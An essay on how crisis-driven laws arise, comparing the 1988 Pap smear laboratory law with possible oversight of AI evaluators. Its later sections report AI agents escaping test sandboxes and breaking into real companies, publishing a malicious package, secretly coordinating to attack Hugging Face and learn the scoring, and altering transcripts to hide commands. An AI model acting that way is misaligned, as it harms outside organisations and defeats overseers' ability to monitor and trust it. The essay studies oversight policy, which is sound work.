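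In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin describe the usual explanation for such laws, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond by regulating. This explanation competes with capture theory, in which industries shape regulation to suit themselves. Carpenter and Sin's events include journalism, such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, and slow epidemics, such as the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide, as well as sudden disasters. The Pap smear scandal resembles the journalism and slow epidemics more than it resembles the disasters Birkland studied.

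The campaign for the 1938 law began years before the elixir deaths. Journalists and consumer groups were already calling for a new law, according to *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration. Congressional committees held hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* covers the whole five-year struggle between interest groups. The bill's supporters had no success for most of that time, then won within about eight months of the deaths.

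The Pap smear scandal ended a stalemate in much the same way, but the law that followed matched the event less closely. Congress responded to an untested medicine in 1938 by requiring approval before sale, while the law it passed in 1988 in response to misread smears mostly concerned other tests.

Officials can also use a tragedy to enlarge their own powers. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, describes the agency's officials doing this repeatedly. HHS was less eager to expand its powers in 1988. Its Inspector General's office wanted authority over doctors' laboratories, but the administration preferred to rewrite the existing rules.

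### Hasty laws, or the only laws possible?

Yale law professor Roberta Romano considers a crisis a bad time to make law, and her paper *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* explains how financial crises lead to poor laws. Legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone understands what went wrong. They pick up existing proposals, often written for unrelated problems, and leave the details to agencies, so Congress can take credit if the law works and blame the agency if it fails. The mistakes then survive because the American system makes any law hard to repeal.

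Romano calls this pattern the "iron law of financial regulation" and gives two main American examples:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at large companies. It required independent audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, counted four studies of whether the independence of these committees improved companies' performance, and none found that it did.
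- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the global financial crisis. Congress ordered regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. Within a year, they had missed 104 deadlines for rules.

The first half of Romano's argument relies on Kingdon. Both expect Congress to use ready-made proposals after a crisis, but Kingdon treats such proposals as a condition of reform, while Romano sees them as a reason to expect the law to fit the problem badly. Finding old proposals in CLIA 1988 therefore supports both theories and does not help choose between them.

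John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that laws made in a hurry often contain flaws, but argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that without a crisis there would usually be no reform at all. He bases this on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. The people whom a financial law protects are numerous and scattered, while the industry is smaller, richer and better organised, so it normally wins. A crisis gives an ambitious politician the chance to organise the public, but the industry regains its advantage once the anger fades.

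Coffee describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve": Congress passes a reform, agencies carry it out with less and less conviction, enforcement weakens, and legislators cut the law back. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) adds that laws last longer when the public can see a villain and the reform clearly addresses what the villain did. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, nobody could have campaigned to repeal the rules on mutual funds. But few voters cared how large a bank must be before it needs close supervision, and Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion.

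| | Romano expects | Coffee expects | What happened with CLIA 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | Little major legislation | Industry blocks reform | A 1976 bill failed, and HHS did not act on much of a 1981 audit |
| Content of the law | Old proposals that fit the problem badly | Some flaws, which later changes usually remove | A close fit for Pap smears and a looser one for doctors' offices |
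| Putting it into effect | Missed deadlines | Hesitant rules and weak enforcement | HHS missed its main deadlines, by 15 years for most readers' tests |
| Later years | Flaws that are hard to repeal | Gradual weakening | Bills to narrow the law failed, but some rules came late or became looser |

The case that the law overreached is stronger for its rules on doctors' offices than for its rules on Pap smears. Each of the eight Pap smear requirements addressed a known fault. The rules for doctors' offices grew out of a dispute over Medicare billing and rested on little evidence of harm to patients, so they look much more like the recycled proposals Romano describes.

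Still, some of the excess came from HHS rather than a rushed Congress. Congress had allowed waivers for simple tests, and HHS cut the list of waived tests more than three years after the law passed, too late for panic to be a good explanation.

Missed deadlines are weak evidence for either theory, since both predict them. Romano also notes that Congress frequently sets unrealistic deadlines, so a law passed without any scandal might have run just as late. The main obstacle to testing readers was the shortage of slides, not the industry pressure that Coffee emphasises. The shortage delayed the test for years, and professional bodies fought the test after it began.

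The law's survival supports Romano's view that laws passed after crises endure. Opponents failed to exempt doctors' laboratories in the 1990s, and a bill to suspend the reader test stalled after passing the House in 2005. Romano (2024) suggests in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* that one reason such laws last is that large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than small ones, so they have less reason to seek repeal. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat around our business". Large laboratories may have felt the same about rules for doctors' offices, although the bills may have failed for other reasons.

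Coffee's point about villains fits the 1997 bill to exempt doctors' laboratories especially well, because the bill made an exception for those that read Pap smears. Even opponents of the law did not try to exempt the test that had caused the scandal. The weakening Coffee predicts is easier to find in the rules than in the statute. The repeated extensions for directors' qualifications are one example. The higher slide limits for computer-assisted reading are less clear evidence of weakening, because the technology had changed the work.

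### Would an expiry date have helped?

Romano wants laws passed in a crisis to expire unless Congress renews them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) describes a fixed end date, called a sunset, and an automatic review for both the statute and the rules made under it. Romano and Levin argue in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* that lawmakers know little about a crisis just after it happens, and that markets change quickly afterwards.

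If CLIA 1988 had carried a five-year limit, Congress would have had to renew it by October 1993, 13 months after most of the rules took effect. A review then would have had almost nothing to assess, because national testing of individual Pap smear readers had not begun and, if Mahkorn is right, HHS had issued the rules without starting the five studies Congress had ordered. A ten-year limit would have run out in 1998, seven years before most readers took a test. A time limit would have worked better if it had run from the date the main rules took effect.

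Coffee's argument suggests a more serious problem with a sunset. Opponents could end the law by blocking its renewal, without having to win a vote to repeal it. The women whom CLIA 1988 protected had never been well organised, and by 1998 the publicity of 1987 was a decade old. Members of Congress who had failed to exempt doctors' laboratories could have demanded the exemption as a condition of renewal.

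On the other hand, Congress ordered the five studies but set no consequence for ignoring them. If the law had been about to expire, HHS and the law's supporters in Congress would have had a strong reason to find out whether it worked. Romano also recommends waivers that would allow small experiments. HHS could have let some laboratories work under a limit of 80 slides a day and others under 100, then reread samples from both. This would not have required an expiry date, but HHS would have had to want the results. Such a trial could have begun to answer a question on which Koss had found only anecdotes in 1989.

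### Scandals that led to no law

Studies that begin with a law and look back for its causes can't show how often scandals lead to laws, because they leave out the scandals that didn't. Suppose ten of 100 scandals lead to laws, and Congress passes two more laws on similar subjects without any scandal. Someone who studied only the laws would find that ten of the 12, or 83%, followed a scandal. They would greatly overestimate the chance that a scandal leads to a law, which is only 10%.

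Romano partly avoids this problem by including laws passed in ordinary times. Using a government list of important banking laws, Romano classified 25 passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten came during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end, and 15 came at other times. The statistical results imply that Congress passed at least one such law in ten of the 21 crisis years and in 12 of the other 63:

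crisis years: 10 ÷ 21 = 48%

other years: 12 ÷ 63 = 19%

Important banking laws were therefore much more common around crises, but most of them passed outside crisis periods. Six of the ten crisis laws belong to the savings and loan crisis, a long series of bank failures whose period lasted a decade, including the two extra years, so some of those laws might have passed anyway. All three crises led to laws, but three is a small sample, and it leaves out milder episodes that were not counted as crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) also questions whether public panic explains major financial laws as well as Romano believes.

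The history of laboratory regulation offers a small check in the other direction, because it includes alarms that did not lead to a law. The four main alarms were the claims of high error rates in the 1960s, the Senate's hearings and fraud investigation in 1975 and 1976, the Inspector General's audit of 1981, and the press reports of 1987. Congress passed a laboratory law after the first and the last. Four cases are too few to support a percentage, and another historian might count the alarms differently.

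The failures cast doubt on some simple explanations for the 1988 law. A ready proposal was not enough, because the Senate had one in 1976 and no law followed. Identifiable victims help a campaign but are not necessary, since Congress passed the 1967 Act largely because of disputed error statistics. An official finding that regulation is failing was not enough either, because Congress did not act after the 1981 audit. The 1987 reports combined a recognisable victim, a trusted test and a front-page story with proposals that officials and lobbyists already had. Four cases are too few to show which of these was essential.

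Unlike laws made after scandals, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 passed outside any of Romano's crisis periods. It repealed the separation between commercial and investment banking that Congress had imposed during the Great Depression. According to Romano, the repeal took decades despite substantial agreement that the old law was flawed. Coffee notes that regulators had been loosening the separation since the 1980s. This fits both theories, because the old crisis law was hard to remove, and when Congress acted without a crisis, it removed restrictions on the industry.

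Laws can be badly designed even without a scandal. The 5,000-test rule for doctors' laboratories, which Congress scrapped before it took effect, came mainly from commercial lobbying that began before the front-page story on Pap smears.

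## How oversight of AI evaluators might arise

As of December 2026, an American company needs no licence, examination or inspection to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. AI developers use these tests to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to give it. Pap smear testing had a similar gap in 1987, when a laboratory with only local, privately insured patients needed no federal approval to read the smears. Several AI tests went badly wrong in 2026. Illinois legislators had voted to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers before the public heard about these problems.

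### Who tests AI models and who pays

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, do much of the testing themselves but also use outside firms. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes two of these firms. Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States, runs cybersecurity tests in simulated networks. Gray Swan, in Pittsburgh, attacks models before release to find their weaknesses.

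METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR relies on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a lot of free use of their models.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, thinks evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) uses larger, well-established industries as the model for the field. Paid testing can expand as developers release more models, without needing more donations. But a developer who dislikes a paid evaluator's findings can hire a different one next time.

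Governments also test models, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. According to the accounting firm EY, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements in May 2026 that give it early access to several developers' models. An executive order formalised early review soon afterwards. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the administration had not published its framework for these reviews, so Congress could not use it in writing its own rules.

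Nobody regularly inspects AI evaluators. METR, for example, reviews developers' risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a list of METR's work. No outside body reviews or tests METR's own work in this way. If an evaluator makes a mistake, the developer is the most likely to notice, because it usually has the records.

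### What the rules require of evaluators

The Illinois law, SB 315, comes closest to regulating outside checkers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and its internal controls every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial accounting, where auditors have had decades to agree on what it means, while AI auditors have no comparable body of standards.

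The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, the fee may not depend on the result and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must then publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days.

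Crowell & Moring says the audits examine a model's risks, but Skadden and another law firm, Latham & Watkins, say they check whether the developer has complied with the law. An auditor who checks only compliance could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests could detect a dangerous model. State inspectors had likewise visited the Tarzana laboratory without looking at its slides.

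California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to let qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find an evaluator.

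In September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It includes independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the administration announced dates for the commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

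| Rule | What developers must do | Standard for outside evaluators or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | General requirements for auditors' competence and independence |
| California and New York laws | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027 | None in the published deadlines |
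| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Arrange outside tests of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | General requirements for expertise, security and confidentiality |

None of these rules requires evaluators to prove that they can find a dangerous model. New York's examination, whatever its faults, tested each Pap smear reader on slides with known answers.

### Tests that attacked real companies

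A misread Pap smear slide harms a patient only through the report, but an AI test can do harm before anyone writes a report, as several did in 2026.

The best-known incident began in July, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

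OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In all six, the models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, in test environments run by Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised.

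In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and it continued even after noting in its written reasoning that the target was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

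Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A low rate is not very reassuring when developers run this many tests. Similarly, a small percentage of wrong reports at a large laboratory amounted to thousands of misread smears.

Models from Meta and OpenAI also got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching company name. Irregular promised better records, monitoring and information sharing, and cut off internet access for the models it tested until it had a new way to contain them.

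Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow the practices set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Like the Pap smear provisions of CLIA 1988, most of these practices address faults that had just been discovered.

| What went wrong in the tests | What Anthropic now asks evaluators to do |
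|---|---|
| Machines had internet access without anyone realising | Block the internet by default and check this before every evaluation |
| The instructions said there was no internet access, so real systems could look simulated | Give an order not to use the internet instead of making a claim about the test |
| A fictional target shared its name with a real company | Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed |
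| Some models had tasks they could not complete as intended | Confirm that each task is solvable |
| Nobody noticed the break-ins for months | Monitor each run continuously and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area |

Safer tests can be less informative. Irregular argued that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions, although the institute found no resulting harm. Banning internet access would prevent such incidents, but evaluators might miss abilities that appear only online. Regulators faced a similar problem with the Pap smear readers' test, which gave people far more time per slide than they might have at work.

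### Falsely reassuring results

A false negative in AI testing is a report that finds no serious danger in a model that has one. The clearest case so far comes from Anthropic's own tests. In September, the company wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the break-ins. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

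Anthropic's first account of the incidents, in July, was also too favourable. It described them as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its transcript (the saved record of its reasoning and actions) and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let it carry on.

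The July search had also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The July search had therefore found three of four known incidents, a false-negative rate of at least 25%. The miss resembled a sampling error, because the search had not covered the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no more incidents of similar severity.

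However, an automated second reader can share the first one's weaknesses. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the target was simulated. But the larger scan found the incident.

Testing before release also leaves out models that a company never plans to release. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym tests, before its release. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype, which even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have examined.

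An evaluator's false-negative rate would be hard to measure from its ordinary work. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models a year, three of them dangerous, and misses 20% of the dangerous ones. In five years it would miss three on average, while an evaluator that misses 40% would miss six. Even if someone eventually discovered every miss, the counts might not distinguish the two evaluators, because the worse one would have about a one in 11 chance of missing three or fewer. A Pap smear laboratory reads enough slides in a month to give better evidence of its false-negative rate.

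Proficiency testing might work better, and Anthropic has shown a way to make the samples. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own scoring. A regulator could give evaluators a mix of ordinary models and models with known faults, and see which faulty ones they catch. Models are easy to copy, so this programme would avoid the shortage of slides that delayed the readers' test until 2005.

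Testing evaluators on models with planted faults would have other problems. Faults planted on purpose may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and evaluators would learn to recognise models they had seen before. Developers might also refuse to hand over a dangerous model. A small test would not distinguish well between evaluators, since one that misses 20% of faults would still catch every fault in a test of ten faulty models about 11% of the time.

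### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access to the model and the records, so the developer can limit what the evaluator studies and publishes. In METR's investigation for OpenAI, the company chose the dates METR would study, excluded its own response and some related incidents, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

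METR did not charge for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stood by its conclusions. Few evaluators would admit this, and the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

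The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices. If all three had read for eight hours each day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each of about 1,300 transcripts, which were extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading and warned that the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

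Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its own incidents. METR will have eight weeks (with the option of more), access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. These terms are better but, like the earlier ones, they exist because a developer agreed to them.

The value of that permission became clearer on 9 October, when OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

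Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

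METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out six weeks before the dismissals became public. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who discloses secrets, even to an invited evaluator. But whatever happened in this case, employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe will probably say less to the next evaluator.

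### How AI evaluation compares with Pap smear screening

Bogdanich opened his first laboratory article with a mother of two who had died. The known victims of the AI tests are organisations, and Anthropic did not name the ones its models attacked. The two it could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Women with misread smears often didn't know about the error either, but many eventually became ill and had a reason to ask questions, while a company that never learns about a break-in may never have a reason to ask.

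A false reassurance about an AI model could harm people without leaving any clear link to the evaluator. If a criminal used a model that an evaluator had cleared, the public would probably blame the criminal or the developer first. A misread Pap smear, by contrast, could be traced directly to the laboratory that had read it.

Stored evidence is in some ways more useful in AI evaluation than in Pap smear screening. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of an incident from January, so it could reconstruct what happened and rerun parts of them under different conditions, which nobody can do with a slide. But the developer usually controls the records. Illinois will require companies to keep unredacted versions of certain published material for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Laboratories must keep Pap smear slides for the same period, but the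 Illinois requirement does not necessarily cover every test transcript.

Transcripts can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had made small alterations to the record so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. This differs from a Pap smear, where blood may hide abnormal cells but the cells being examined cannot falsify the slide.

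AI evaluators agree less on the right answer than slide readers did, and slide readers often disagreed. A hacking exercise has a clear result, because a model either retrieves the hidden data or does not. Whether the model's behaviour reveals a lasting fault is a matter of interpretation, and Anthropic changed its own within six weeks. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do to a real company.

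Paying Pap smear readers by the slide gave them a reason to hurry. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators are paid in a similar way. Their time pressure is more likely to come from a developer that wants to release a model or from the need to explain an incident quickly. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the break-ins promptly. Price competition could become a problem under the Illinois law, because any developer that wants only a certificate of compliance will have a reason to choose a cheap, undemanding auditor, as some doctors chose cheap laboratories.

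Officials already have some legal powers over AI companies. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In California, covered employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for whistleblowing, Wilson Sonsini notes, though it is unclear whether conversations with an outside evaluator would qualify. HCFA had jurisdiction over many of the Pap mills but no workload limit to enforce. An official who investigated an AI evaluator would likewise lack an agreed standard for a competent test.

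As in 1988, Congress has proposals to draw on. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced *S. 3952* (2026), a bill to establish AI standards. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, one from each party, circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first part covers frontier AI governance. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers but leaves open how to accredit them, control their conflicts of interest and assign legal liability. The paper discloses its authors' interest in the proposal.

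### A law after a scandal

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that incidents can make the American government act quickly. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In October, another incident prompted the first action by the administration's AI task force. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

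These are commitments and instructions, which officials can produce faster than Congress can pass a law. They apply to developers, although an outside firm had set up many of the faulty tests. A scandal about evaluators would probably need a more direct failure, such as an evaluator that approved a model despite clear warnings in its own records, followed by harm to people the public could identify.

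Waiting for such a case could be very dangerous. Even at a Pap mill, each misread smear endangered one woman, but a developer can release a wrongly cleared model to millions of people at once, so the first clear failure might be far larger than the scandal of 1987. Congress could also respond to the wrong failure. A law passed in response to the 2026 break-ins would presumably require secure test environments, which would protect companies like Hugging Face but would not make evaluators better at detecting dangerous models.

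CLIA 1988 is partly reassuring on this point, because Congress responded to a scandal about one test with a law that covered many kinds of laboratory work. It could do so because auditors and lobbyists had already prepared the broader proposals. Anyone who wants a future AI law to cover evaluators' accuracy and independence therefore has a reason to draft those provisions now.

### Rules before a scandal

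Legislators can act before companies disclose incidents, as those in Illinois did. The legislature had passed SB 315 by June 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the law cannot be a response to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a month later. OpenAI had endorsed the emerging framework of state laws as a basis for a national standard, so the industry was not united against regulation.

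Outside testing also has wide support in principle. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report that participants in an international policy dialogue generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond government institutes. Such agreement is easy to give because it commits nobody to a particular examination or to paying for it.

The main argument against early rules is that nobody knows enough to write them well. Anthropic wrote its practices for evaluators only after seeing how tests had failed, and legislators in the spring would probably not have thought to require that every hacking exercise be solvable. Congress ordered tests for individual Pap smear readers before anyone had enough slides, and most readers went untested until 2005. Illinois could similarly end up with annual audits that follow the statute closely but reveal little about safety.

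That argument is much weaker for record keeping and access. An evaluator can save its transcripts without knowing the right way to measure danger, and later investigators can apply better methods to them. Legislators could also require developers to let outside investigators choose which records to examine after a serious incident. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether the company would invite it back.

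### Private standards that governments adopt

State governments have already adopted one private idea about AI safety. METR developed an early approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Many companies adopted policies based on it, and California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. CLIA 1988 relied on private bodies more directly by letting laboratories qualify through private accreditation.

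Anthropic's testing practices could develop in the same way. Other developers could ask evaluators to follow these practices, an accreditation body could inspect for compliance, and a government could then accept the accreditation. People who run tests would write the technical details and could revise them faster than a legislature could amend a law. Because several developers used Irregular, persuading a few firms to adopt better practices could make many tests safer.

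But in this case a company whose models need testing is writing rules for the organisations that test them. Anthropic's list covers isolation, instructions and monitoring, but it does not give evaluators the right to choose what they investigate, publish unwelcome results or keep their access after doing so. Voluntary standards may work fairly well for stopping tests from breaking into other people's computers, because developers and the public both benefit. Their interests can diverge when an evaluator finds a reason to delay a profitable model.

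Government approval would not necessarily correct this. Developers, evaluators and consultants all have money at stake in the questions Alvarez & Marsal leaves open about accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. HHS had to judge private laboratory programmes against federal standards and reinspect a sample of the laboratories those programmes approved. A government that accepted accreditation of AI evaluators would need its own standards and inspectors to do the same.
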